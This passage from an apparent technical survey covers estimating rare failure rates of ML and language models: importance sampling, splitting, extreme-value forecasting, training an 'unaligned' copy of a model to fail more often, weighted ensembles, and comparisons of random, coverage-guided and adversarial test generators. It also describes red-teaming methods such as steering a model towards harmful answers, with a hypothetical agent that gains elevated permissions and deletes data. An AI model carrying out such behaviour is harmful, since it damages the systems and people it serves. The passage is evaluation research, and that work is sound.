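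Suppose one picture in 100,000 sent to the digit classifier is a 4 with a closed top on dark paper, the classifier misreads one in ten of these, and it makes no other mistakes. The failure probability θ is then 10⁻⁶. A tester who draws only pictures of this sort sees a failure one time in ten, and each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁵. If 900 pictures produce 90 failures, the estimate is 90 × 10⁻⁵/900, or 10⁻⁶, and its relative error is √(0.9/(0.1 × 900)), or 10%. Ordinary random sampling would need about 10⁸ tests to reach the same relative error. If the oracle is a person who takes five seconds a picture, checking the 900 answers takes 75 minutes.

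Suppose that the classifier also misreads smudged 7s, and that they cause just as many failures. The true θ is then 2 × 10⁻⁶, but the proposal contains no 7s, so the tester still gets an estimate of 10⁻⁶ with an apparent error of 10%. Taking 90,000 pictures would reduce the apparent error to 1%, but the estimate would still be about half the true value.

One repair is to draw half the tests from ordinary traffic, so that the proposal can produce every input. With 1,800 tests, 900 are ordinary, and the chance that they include a misread 7 is about one in a thousand. If one is included, its weight is about 2, so it adds 2/1,800 to the estimate and makes it several hundred times too high. The method is now right on average, but in 999 runs out of 1,000 the estimate is still half the true value.

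Engineers used importance sampling to speed up simulated tests of automated vehicles before anyone tried it on language models. They can make other cars cut in abruptly much more often than on real roads, then weight each crash in proportion to how likely those manoeuvres are in real traffic. This weighting requires a statistical model of how people drive.

### Splitting

*Splitting* reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. In a simulated drive, for example, a car cannot hit a pedestrian without first coming within ten metres, then five, and so on. The probability of a collision is the product of the probabilities of passing each stage, given that the car passed the one before:

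θ = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(failure, given the last stage).

The tester runs 1,000 drives and keeps the 100 that came closest to a pedestrian. The tester then makes ten copies of each, which continue from the moment of closest approach with new random events. If one run in ten passes each stage, the estimated probability of passing all six stages is 10⁻⁶.

If the copies behave independently, the relative variances of the stages add. With 1,000 runs per stage, each stage contributes 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009, so the six stages add up to 0.054, which is a relative error of 23%. Reducing the error to 10% takes 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in all, about 1/3,000 of what plain sampling needs. In practice, copies of the same drive resemble each other, so the real error is larger.

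Splitting needs a score that shows how close a run came to failing. The binary search has no visible near misses, since it returns the right position until it crashes. The size of lo + hi would work as a score, but only someone who already suspected an overflow would think to measure it.

### Rare outputs from random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark for this problem with known answers. The task is to estimate how often random text makes a model output a chosen target token. The models always output the token with the highest score, or *logit*, so only the input is random.

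Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish tokens, or capital letters after "He screamed:". Each distribution draws tokens independently, so the exact probability of any input is easy to compute. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) per distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. Plain sampling with that budget would usually fail to produce the target.

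Two of the methods for estimating rare failures are forms of importance sampling. One calculates how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, and gives tokens that would raise it a higher chance of being sampled. It treats positions separately, so it can miss an output that depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same. The other method takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's logit.

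The other two methods estimate the target's probability without searching for an input that produces it. The simpler one records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and uses the curve to estimate the probability that the gap reaches zero. The more elaborate one, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), splits the model's final activations into two parts and recombines every first part with every second part. For example, a target might need two features, one in each part, to be strong at once. If each is strong in one input out of 100 and they are independent, 1,000 inputs will most likely contain no example of both, but their million recombinations will contain about 100. QLD assumes this independence, so if the two features never occur together, it still reports a probability of 10⁻⁴ when the true probability is zero.

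To score an estimate, Wu and Hilton took the ratio R of the true probability to the estimate and computed R − ln R − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The average scores, where lower is better, were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (stands for plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
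| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best, and the random walk held up best as the models grew. But even its score of 1.48 is about the same as the score for overestimating every probability tenfold. The scores also overstate how accurate the methods would be in the field, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have. They made this adjustment because many raw estimates were exactly zero, for which the scoring formula is undefined.

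They remain interested in methods that don't need a search, because a search can fail even when the probability is easy to estimate. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled number that nobody can feasibly work backwards from. Finding an input that gives one particular hash is hopeless, but we can easily estimate its probability by treating the hash as random. Importance sampling would most likely also give an estimate of zero for a failure that depends on a secret password in the prompt.

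### Splitting among activations

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same benchmark in July 2026, with the same three models and reference probabilities. Here too the input is random and the output is not. Their method applies splitting to the model's final activations, which can change gradually, whereas text changes a whole token at a time:

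1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs, record the activations, and fit a distribution to them with heavier tails than a bell curve.
2. Start with 2,000 activations, and score each by how far the target's logit is above or below the highest other logit.
3. Keep the best 40% and copy them until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy by up to 900 small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that falls below the current threshold.
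5. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, where the model outputs the target, and multiply the shares that survived.

A probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is a little under 10⁻⁹.

Parulekar and Liu also replaced the scoring rule. Theirs stays finite when an estimate is zero, so it needs no adjustment with the true probabilities, and the user can set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The average losses for splitting and for QLD were:

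| Model | Equal penalties: splitting / QLD | Underestimates penalised more: splitting / QLD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17 / 67 | 670 / 8 |
| 2 layers | 51 / 54 | 20,500 / 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 28 / 47 | 4,547 / 857 |

QLD tends to overestimate, which limits its loss when underestimates are penalized more heavily. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but some of its estimates are far too low. Importance sampling, which ranked first in 2024, ranked last under both rules, with average losses between 225 and 707 even with equal penalties, because it so often found no triggering input and returned zero. Part of the change in ranking is due to Parulekar and Liu fixing a bug in QLD, but the earlier ranking also seems to have depended a good deal on the adjustment.

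None of these estimates is precise. Within a single model and input distribution, the splitting method's errors had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude across target tokens, or a factor of 5 to over 1,000. The reference values are uncertain too. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ is expected only about four times in 2³² inputs, so its reference value has a relative error of 48%. Splitting's advantage over QLD was mostly on the rarest tokens, and it no longer beat QLD consistently under equal penalties when Parulekar and Liu dropped the least certain targets.

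Splitting also saves less computation over plain sampling than it appears to. By Parulekar and Liu's count of arithmetic operations, one splitting estimate takes over 100 times as much computation as 65,536 runs of the two-layer model, or roughly as much as eight million plain samples. That is still far less than plain sampling needs for a single token with a probability of 10⁻⁹, which it would produce about once in a billion inputs. But every plain sample counts towards the estimates for all the target tokens. Estimating the probabilities of 256 tokens by splitting takes about as much computation as two billion plain samples, nearly half the number used to compute the reference values.

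The main assumption, made in step 1, is that the activations follow a heavy-tailed distribution. In a check on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low when a bell curve was used instead, compared with one under the default setting. Both distributions fit the bulk of the activations but differ in the far tail, where there is hardly any data to choose between them. The random steps may also reach activations that no real text produces. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certification.

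### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

When a model is in use, both the prompt and the randomly sampled tokens vary. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) combines these two sources of variation through a query's *elicitation probability*, which is how often the model shows a given behaviour across repeated samples of its answer to that query. Parulekar and Liu describe the aim as using extreme value theory to forecast how the risk grows from a small evaluation to full deployment.

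According to that theory, the values above a high threshold follow one family of curves for a very wide range of distributions. A tester can therefore fit a curve to the few highest values in a sample and extend it. In a simplified example, 100 out of 1,000 test queries have an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, ten are above 10⁻⁵, and one is above 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in the probability threshold leaves a tenth as many queries. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million queries will have an elicitation probability of about 0.1. A tester who sampled each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not see the behaviour, but it would be quite likely to appear among a million queries from users.

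The forecast needs no proposal distribution, and it allows for the possibility that a few queries can account for most of the risk. But it assumes that the million queries come from the same distribution as the thousand. The line must also bend eventually, because no probability exceeds 1. If one user in 100,000 pastes in a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat the model's safety training, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. The other queries would then give no indication of how steeply the curve rises once jailbreaks are included.

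### Training a copy of the model to fail

For a fixed prompt, all the randomness is in the output, and importance sampling has a natural advantage. The model itself supplies the exact probability of any output, as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. What remains is to find a proposal that fails often. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, published in September 2026, use a copy of the model with altered weights:

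1. Sample a batch of outputs from the copy.
2. Adjust the copy's weights to raise a *surrogate*, a smooth score that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely, minus a penalty for departing from the original model.
3. Strengthen the penalty if the importance weights in the batch have become very uneven, and relax it if they are more even than necessary.
4. After a few hundred rounds, draw fresh outputs from the finished copy, add up the importance weights of those that fail, and divide by the total number of outputs drawn.

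The surrogate can reward behavior broader than the failure itself. For example, if the failure is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data, the surrogate can reward any use of the delete command. The copy will then also produce many harmless deletions, but step 4 counts these as zero.

The penalty matters because a proposal can fail often and still be a bad one. Yang and colleagues split the estimate's relative variance into two parts:

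relative variance = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of the copy's outputs that fail, and χ² measures how much the copy's mixture of failures differs from the original model's, with zero meaning that the two match. If r = 0.1 and χ² = 0, the bracket is 9, and 900 samples give a 10% error, as before. Suppose instead that the original model's failures are split evenly between two kinds, but 99% of the copy's failures are of the first kind. Then χ² is 0.5²/0.99 + 0.5²/0.01 − 1, or about 24, and with the same r, a 10% error requires about 25,000 samples.

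A tester who stops at 900 samples may never notice that the copy neglects one kind of failure. The samples contain about 90 failures, and there is a 40% chance (0.99⁹⁰) that none is of the neglected kind. In that case all the importance weights look alike, the apparent error is 10%, and the estimate is half the true value. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use the weights observed during training to confirm that the copy covers failures they have not observed.

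They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with about 120 million parameters, and on a version of Google's Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. In most of the more than 300 events, a given token appeared somewhere in an output of up to 50 tokens. Others required several tokens, or a high score from a simple profanity classifier. For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used to train the copy. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, meaning that 95% of repeated estimates for a typical event were within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

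The accuracy check is the best part of the study. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, plain sampling would need about 10¹¹ outputs to produce a reference value with a 10% error. Yang and colleagues instead generate ordinary outputs and add up the probability the model assigns to the target token at each step, stopping if the token appears. If that probability is 10⁻¹⁰ at each of ten steps, the output contributes 10⁻⁹ even if the token never appears. The reference values for the rarest events reported have relative errors of about 1%.

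But this trick also solves the original problem, more accurately than the method it checks, so single tokens don't require a retrained copy. Yang and colleagues left the trick out of the methods they compared because it doesn't work for realistic failures, such as an agent deleting a database. But those failures also have no comparable reference value, so the factor of 800 may not carry over to them.

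Other methods struggled with events this rare. Yang and colleagues report that a random-walk method by Dorman and colleagues found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Angell and colleagues steer the model's activations towards harmful answers. This improved efficiency by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful outputs with a probability of around 10⁻⁴, but their method needs examples of the failure to begin with.

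### Reallocating effort among partial answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) also fixes the prompt and lets the output vary, but it needs no proposal distribution because every token comes from the original model. At several checkpoints, the program pauses all the unfinished answers, sorts them into bins by how likely they seem to end in a failure, and divides the available runs among the bins. It copies beginnings that seem likely to lead to a failure and drops others. Each answer has a weight, and the program adjusts the weights so that the total in each bin stays the same.

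Suppose that 1,000 answers start with a weight of 0.001 each. At the first checkpoint, 990 look harmless and ten have turned hostile. Each bin then gets 500 runs. The hostile bin's total weight of 0.01 is split among 500 copies, giving each a weight of 0.00002, and the harmless bin's 0.99 is split among 500 runs with a weight of 0.00198 each. If five of the hostile copies end in a toxic story and no other answer does, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 1,000 plain samples would probably contain no toxic story.

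Liu and colleagues sort the answers by either a score of the text so far or the model's activations, which previous research found to contain early signs of whether an answer will be safe. They prove that the estimate is right on average for any choice of bins, although a poor choice increases its variance. In the example, one harmless-looking answer that turned toxic at the last moment would add 0.00198 to the estimate, making it about 20 times as high. The 500 hostile copies also come from only ten beginnings, so they are much less informative than 500 separate answers.

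Liu and colleagues report that their method is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on several safety-related tasks, with both small models and large modern ones. The method also helps when the definition of a failure changes. The weighted answers are still a fair sample of the original model's output, so a tester can rescore them under the new definition. However, a proposal tuned to the old definition may produce few of the failures that count under the new one.

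### What deployment rarely provides

All these estimates refer to a stated input distribution. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling needs the exact probability of each input. This is easy to calculate when tokens are independent, but nobody has a formula for the probability of the prompts that people send. Wu and Hilton suggest generating the inputs with a second model, or using a distribution broad enough to give every possible prompt some probability. Either option allows the calculation, but it then estimates the failure rate under the substitute distribution, which may be far from θ in use.

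Fixing the prompt avoids that difficulty, but the failure probability for one prompt can differ greatly from the average over all prompts. Suppose a failure has a probability of 10⁻⁹ for nearly every prompt but 0.5 for one prompt in a million. The average is then about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so even a perfect measurement on a typical prompt would be about 500 times lower than the average.

Long outputs are a problem for importance sampling in particular, because an output's weight is the product of one factor per token. If the factors typically differ from 1 by 5% in either direction, the weight of a 50-token output varies by about 40%. Over the 10,000 tokens of an agent's run, the weight varies by a factor of about 150, so a handful of runs dominate the estimate. Replies from websites and tools cancel out of the weight if those websites and tools respond to the copy as they would to the original.

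The oracle also has to be far more reliable than in ordinary testing. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 and the true θ is 10⁻⁶, plain sampling gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁴, nearly all of it false alarms. The studies avoid this by choosing failures that a program can recognise exactly, such as a token. For less clear-cut failures, Wu and Hilton propose a definition such as "GPT-4 says that this code contains a bug". This definition is precise, but the estimate then reflects GPT-4's judgements as much as the code. Methods that produce many failures make it practical again for people to check them, although someone also has to read the answers that the oracle passed.

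No amount of checking can show that a proposal distribution reaches every kind of failure. Plain random sampling can bound the total probability of the failures the proposal misses, but only through the zero-failure bound. Showing that this probability is below 10⁻⁶ therefore takes three million passing tests, and importance sampling was supposed to avoid running that many.

High estimates are easier to trust than low ones. A nonnegative estimate that is right on average exceeds 20θ at most 5% of the time, since otherwise its average would be above θ. If the estimate is 10⁻⁶, we can therefore be 95% confident that θ is at least 5 × 10⁻⁸, however poor the proposal or the bins. This bound applies to retrained copies and weighted answers, but not to splitting among activations, where the fitted distribution can bias the result. A low estimate gives no similar upper bound on θ. An estimate of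 10⁻¹² may mean that failures are extremely rare, or that the method missed the inputs that cause them.

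## Random, coverage-guided and adversarial test generation compared

The method used to generate a test suite affects whether it includes the inputs that cause failures. A tester can draw inputs at random, favour inputs that add coverage, or search directly for inputs that fail. These methods optimise different things and need different amounts of computation per test, so a fair comparison has to consider both.

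### Random sampling and random mutation

Random sampling repeatedly draws an input from a stated distribution, runs the system on it once, and gets one verdict from the oracle, without optimising anything.

Random mutation starts from a *seed input* that the system handles correctly and changes it at random, for example by adding a small random amount to every pixel. Each test again takes one run, but judging the result takes almost no work, because the tester assumes that the seed's label still applies. The share of tests that fail no longer estimates θ, because the altered copies may be nothing like the inputs that users send.

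### Keeping the inputs that add coverage

Coverage-guided tools usually extend random mutation with a growing collection of saved inputs:

1. Choose a saved input, which at first is one of the seeds.
2. Change it at random.
3. Run the network on the result and record the activations.
4. If the answer is wrong, report a failure.
5. If the input covers something new, save it for further changes.
6. Repeat until the time runs out.

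Coverage-guided tools differ mainly in which inputs they treat as new. TensorFuzz, one of the earliest, saves an input if its activations are further than a set distance from those of every input already saved. *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepHunter as picking seeds at random and using finer measures, such as activation sections and corner cases. Each test requires one run plus the record-keeping. The loop optimises coverage and finds any failures as a by-product.

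DeepXplore, the tool that introduced neuron coverage, calculates how to change the input. It takes several networks trained for the same task and a picture x that they all give the label c. It then picks one network, j, and changes the picture to increase

Σ over the other networks of P(c) − λ₁ × P_j(c) + λ₂ × activation of an uncovered neuron,

where P(c) is the probability that a network gives to the label c. The first two terms push network j to disagree with the others, and the last one raises coverage. Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, describe this as differential testing by gradient ascent. The *gradient* gives the rate at which the objective would rise with each pixel, and gradient ascent repeatedly moves the picture a little in that direction. Computing a gradient takes roughly twice as long as running a network, so each step costs about three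 runs of every network involved.

Suppose three networks assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 to the label "4". The third is network j, and the uncovered neuron's activation is 0. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the objective is 0.75. A change that lowers the third network's probability to 0.4 raises the objective to 1.30. A change that raises the neuron's activation to 6 and leaves all three probabilities the same gives 1.35, a higher score, although it brings the networks no closer to disagreeing. With λ₂ = 0.05, the second change would score only 1.05, less than the first, so the tester's choice of λ₂ determines how strongly the search favors coverage over disagreement.

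### Searching directly for failures

A gradient attack drops the coverage term. It uses the network's *loss*, a number that grows as the network gives the right label a lower probability. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step,

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss),

which changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The change that turned a 4 into a 9 in the weighted-sum classifier was a step of this kind. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and pulls the picture back whenever it is more than ε away from the seed. Ten steps cost about 30 runs. Both attacks need access to the weights, or at least to the gradients.

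Evolutionary search needs only the network's outputs. It scores a population of altered inputs by how close each is to causing a failure, for example by how far the correct label's score exceeds the next highest. It then discards the inputs farthest from failure, copies the closest, changes the copies at random and repeats. A population of 100 over 50 generations takes 5,000 runs. DeepJanus searches for misread digits this way. Riccio and Tonella (2022) explain in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that it converts each digit into curves and moves their control points, so the results still look like pen strokes. It also rewards variety among the inputs it finds.

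Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, train a second network to predict failures. They worked with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards:

1. During training, record each starting situation, the stage of training and whether the agent failed.
2. Train the predictor to estimate the probability of failure from the starting situation and the stage.
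3. When the agent is finished, draw many starting situations from the ordinary distribution and run the agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability.
4. Repeat until the agent fails.

Early versions of an agent fail far more often than the final one, so they provide many failures for training the predictor. The method requires training the predictor once. Each test then takes many predictions, which need little compute, and one full run.

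### How much slower a systematic method can afford to be

A method that chooses its tests carefully takes longer per test. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculated how much longer it can take before random testing becomes more efficient. Their ideal systematic method divides the inputs into k homogeneous cells and tests each cell exactly once, in random order. A random test takes one unit of time and a systematic test takes c units. The goal is to reach a "degree of confidence" x, meaning that the tested cells contain a share x of all inputs.

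The systematic method covers an average of 1/k of the inputs with each test, so it needs xk tests, which take cxk units of time. For random testing, consider a cell that holds a share p of the inputs. After n random tests it is still untested with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−np), so on average it adds at most p × e^(−np) to the untested share. That product is largest when p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en). All k cells together therefore leave at most k/(en) untested, and random testing reaches x by n = k/(e(1 − x)) at the latest. This is sooner than cxk if

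c > 1/(ex − ex²).

The limit does not depend on the number of cells. For x = 0.9, it is 4.09 times the duration of a random test, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, even the ideal method is less efficient than random testing once its tests take more than 41 milliseconds. For x = 0.99, the limit is 37 times the duration of a random test.

The limit overstates how slow the systematic method can be and still beat random testing. With cells of equal size, random testing is faster when c exceeds about −ln(1 − x)/x, which is 2.6 for x = 90% and 4.7 for x = 99%. In Böhme and Paul's simulations of four arrangements of 1,000 cells, the true limit at 99% never exceeded 7. In their example of 100 equal cells with c = 2, random testing has covered 55% of the inputs after 80 units of time, and the systematic method 40%. Both reach 80% after 160 units. The systematic method finishes at 200, while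 random testing increasingly retests cells it has already covered.

If the goal is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time, a systematic method can take longer per test when the cells are smaller and failures are therefore rarer. Suppose a program has a million paths, the rarest of which handles one input in 10⁸, and an hour allows 360,000 random tests at 10 milliseconds each. To reach the most paths in that hour, Böhme and Paul would choose the systematic method only if it took less than about a second per test, or 100 times as long as a random one. In one of their simulations, where most cells were tiny and most errors were in tiny cells, 10,000 random tests exposed fewer than 3 of 20 errors. A systematic method could again take 100 times as long per test and still find as many errors in the same time.

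These results depend on assumptions that learned systems mostly violate:

- Nobody can list a network's homogeneous cells. A real tool tests some cells repeatedly and misses others, so its tests must be even cheaper than the limit suggests.
- Böhme and Paul assume that an input that fails once always fails, which is not true of a language model with random outputs.
- The number of cells cancels out of the cost ratio but not out of the time. With a trillion equal cells, reaching 90% takes 2.3 trillion random tests. With the 10²³⁶ cells of dark and light pixels, neither method gets anywhere near it.
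- The systematic method visits cells in random order, whereas an adversarial search goes first to the places where it expects failures.

The last difference matters most. The limit is a useful warning about coverage-guided tools, which spend time reaching new cells whether or not failures are likely there. It does not restrict gradient attacks or failure predictors, which can take much longer per test than random testing and still find failures far more efficiently overall.

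### Random runs against a failure predictor

Uesato and colleagues compared random testing and their predictor on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks, and any collision with a wall was a failure. In the other, an agent kept a humanoid body upright from randomly chosen standing positions, and a fall was a failure. They tested five agents for each task. The first four rows below give the median case:

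| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Average runs to the first failure, random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Average runs to the first failure, predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Average time, random | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Average time, predictor (including its training) | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Runs to estimate θ within a factor of three, random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate θ within a factor of three, predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

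The median agents had failure rates of about 10⁻³ and 9 × 10⁻⁶, with the humanoid agent having the lower rate. It had learned its task in fewer than 300,000 runs, and a tester would have needed more random runs than that to have a 95% chance of seeing it fall even once.

Each humanoid run chosen by the predictor took about 11 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for a random run. That ratio is slightly above Böhme and Paul's limit for 90%, but the predictor found a failure 61 times as fast as random testing, even counting its training time.

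The predictor needed about 3,000 times fewer runs than random testing to find a fall, but only 34 times fewer to estimate θ, how often falls happen. Finding a failure requires only one bad starting position, while an estimate of θ, made here by reweighting samples, has to include all the common ways of failing in the right proportions. Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against up to 20 million ordinary runs, so the predictor cannot have overlooked a large share of the failures on these two tasks.

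The method works only if the final agent fails in ways related to those of its earlier versions. A simpler search, which reran the exact starting situations in which earlier versions of the humanoid agent had failed, usually found a fall after about 10,000 runs. But it found none for one of the five agents, which had learned to handle all those situations and still fell when started from others.

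Random testing was also poor at comparing agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different stages of training, 36 never failed in the random tests, so the tester could not choose between them. Using the predictor, Uesato and colleagues picked a version with less than a third of the failure rate.

### Random changes against computed changes

Ma and colleagues began their study of combinatorial coverage with random mutation. They took 1,000 images of digits that two small networks classified correctly and made 10,000 copies of each, changing every pixel by a random amount of up to 15% of the brightness range. One network misclassified at least one copy of 194 of the images, and the other misclassified at least one copy of 178. They concluded that random testing is worth trying first because it is simple and finds the images that lie close to a boundary between two classes.

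They then tried their coverage-guided tool, DeepCT. It chooses a pair of neurons and an on-off state that no test has reached, then uses a solver to calculate the smallest change to the picture that produces this state. In both networks, it found failing copies of all 50 further digits. When it covered only the first layer, this took an average of 4,073 tests per digit in one network and 8,547 in the other. Random testing found no failing copies with 10,000 tests per digit.

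That comparison was unfair to random testing. Ma and colleagues had first removed the 266 digits for which random changes had caused an error in either network, and they drew the 50 from the rest, so random testing was bound to score zero. The experiment also had no control that computed changes without regard to coverage, such as a gradient attack. DeepCT may therefore have succeeded because of the solver's precise changes to the pixels, with little contribution from the pairs of neurons. Ma and colleagues also doubt that the solver can handle large networks.

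Each of the 50 digits passed 10,000 random tests, so by the zero-failure bound, less than 0.03% of random changes to each digit cause an error. But every digit also had altered copies within the same range of changes that did cause errors.

### Coverage guidance against gradient attacks

Wang and colleagues compared a gradient-based search with ADAPT, a coverage-guided tool, for equal lengths of time. Their search pushes a picture towards a wrong label, as an attack does. It keeps pictures where the loss has levelled off, which are the strongest adversarial examples nearby, and also some where the loss is still changing steeply. They judged the tests by how much they helped in retraining. After adding the tests to the training data, they measured each network's accuracy on adversarial pictures made with FGSM and PGD. The averages for four sets of pictures were:

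| Time for generating tests | Failing inputs: gradient / coverage | Gain in accuracy, percentage points: gradient / coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3,313 / 4,480 | 29.3 / 16.0 |
| 10 minutes | 6,712 / 9,026 | 38.6 / 24.3 |
| 20 minutes | 13,667 / 17,864 | 51.1 / 34.2 |

ADAPT found about a third more failing inputs, but they were less useful. Wang and colleagues explain that ADAPT tends to make many tests around the same seed to raise coverage, and that not all of these tests help make the network more robust.

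The measure of success favoured the gradient-based search because gradient attacks also produced the images used for scoring. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues retrained networks on images from gradient attacks and tested them on images from three coverage-guided tools. Accuracy was 19 to 26 points lower than on images from the attacks. Coverage-guided tools therefore find failures that retraining on gradient attacks does not fix.

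Neither experiment included random mutation, so they cannot show how much of ADAPT's output was due to coverage guidance. Ren and colleagues did include it in their experiment with altered texts, where the best guidance produced 29% more errors than random mutation.

### When the failing input is not a real failure

These comparisons all count failures, and a generator can inflate its count by producing inputs that have no right answer. Riccio and Tonella define a *valid input* as one that a person can confidently give a label from the system's domain. A picture of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier, although the classifier will still output the name of an animal.

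A reported failure may not be real even when the input is valid. Most generators give an altered picture the same label as its seed, but altering a 5 may turn it into a readable 6. If the classifier then labels it a 6, the tool wrongly reports an error. Ahuja and colleagues, for example, rotated handwritten digits by 30, 60 and 90 degrees and assumed that the labels stayed the same. A 1 rotated by 90 degrees looks like a dash, so nobody could confidently call it a 1.

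Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people to label pictures from five generators, each of which had caused a misclassification. Two people judged every picture, and the researchers discarded those on which the two disagreed about validity. The seeds were all 5s, taken either from handwritten digits or from photographs of house numbers. Multiplying the share of valid pictures by the share of those that kept their label gives a rough share of real failures:

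| Generator | Handwriting: valid / label kept | Real failures | House numbers: valid / label kept | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 75% | 77% / 79% | 61% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 99% | 96% / 50% | 48% |
| Sinvad | 100% / 58% | 58% | 90% / 9% | 8% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 53% | 81% / 46% | 37% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 93% | 61% / 9% | 5% |

DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, while Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal values from which a generative network produces an image. Images made the second way show realistic house numbers, but often not the number in the original image. If Sinvad reported 500 misread house numbers in the time DeepXplore took to report 100, only about 40 of Sinvad's would be real failures, compared with about 61 of DeepXplore's.

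The percentages for house numbers are less certain because the two judges disagreed about the validity of roughly a quarter of the pictures. A third set, photographs of pizza, had only 20 pictures per generator, and at least 83% of the valid ones kept their label. The problem depends on the data as well as the generator.

Automatic filters save people the work of judging generated inputs but can change how the generators rank. In Riccio and Tonella's study, two autoencoder-based filters agreed with people 78% of the time on average. On handwritten digits, one filter accepted 97% of Sinvad's pictures and 37% of DLFuzz's, mainly because DLFuzz's noise lightened the black background. A tester who trusted this filter would prefer Sinvad, although people found real failures in 99% of DLFuzz's pictures and 58% of Sinvad's.

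Uesato and colleagues' predictor avoids the problem because every test starts from the ordinary distribution and the simulator shows whether the car hit a wall. This also limits the search to situations the simulator can generate.

### Counting kinds of failure

A generator can produce thousands of real failures that are nearly all alike, so the organisers of a competition held in April 2026 also scored variety. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) reports how four tools tested language-model assistants that answer drivers' questions from a car manual. A failure was an answer that left out a relevant safety warning. Each tool had two hours per run, and the organisers tried eight combinations of assistant, manual and language model, with six runs of each.

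To measure *failure coverage*, they pooled the failing questions from all the tools and grouped similar ones into clusters. A tool's coverage is the share of these clusters in which it found at least one failure. They also counted how many of the manual's warnings a tool had caused an assistant to leave out. Their baseline was a language model that wrote natural-sounding questions about randomly chosen warnings. Averaged over the eight combinations, the results were:

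| Generator | Tests that failed | Failure clusters reached | Warnings left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 43% | 83% | 54% |
| Exida | 57% | 79% | 36% |
| Warnless | 43% | 81% | 42% |
| CRISP | 28% | 67% | 38% |
| Random baseline | 28% | 85% | 41% |

The random baseline, which spread its questions evenly over the manual, reached more clusters than any of the tools, although only 28% of its tests failed. Warnless returned more often to warnings that had already caused failures, which raises the failure rate but not necessarily their variety. ATLAS gave priority to finding new failures and exposed the most warnings by a wide margin. It won the competition, whose score averaged all three columns.

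ATLAS and the random baseline each came first on one measure of variety. Clusters depend on how the questions are worded, so two clusters may concern the same warning. The clusters also include only failures that at least one generator found, so 85% is not the share of all existing kinds of failure. The number of different warnings is probably the better guide for a manufacturer, because each warning needs a separate repair.

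The oracle, another language model, adds some uncertainty. When Sorokin and colleagues checked it against human-validated answers, it scored 0.824 out of 1 on a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases. The baseline's 28% is also not an estimate of θ for drivers, because their questions often don't concern a safety warning.

### Existence, frequency and variety

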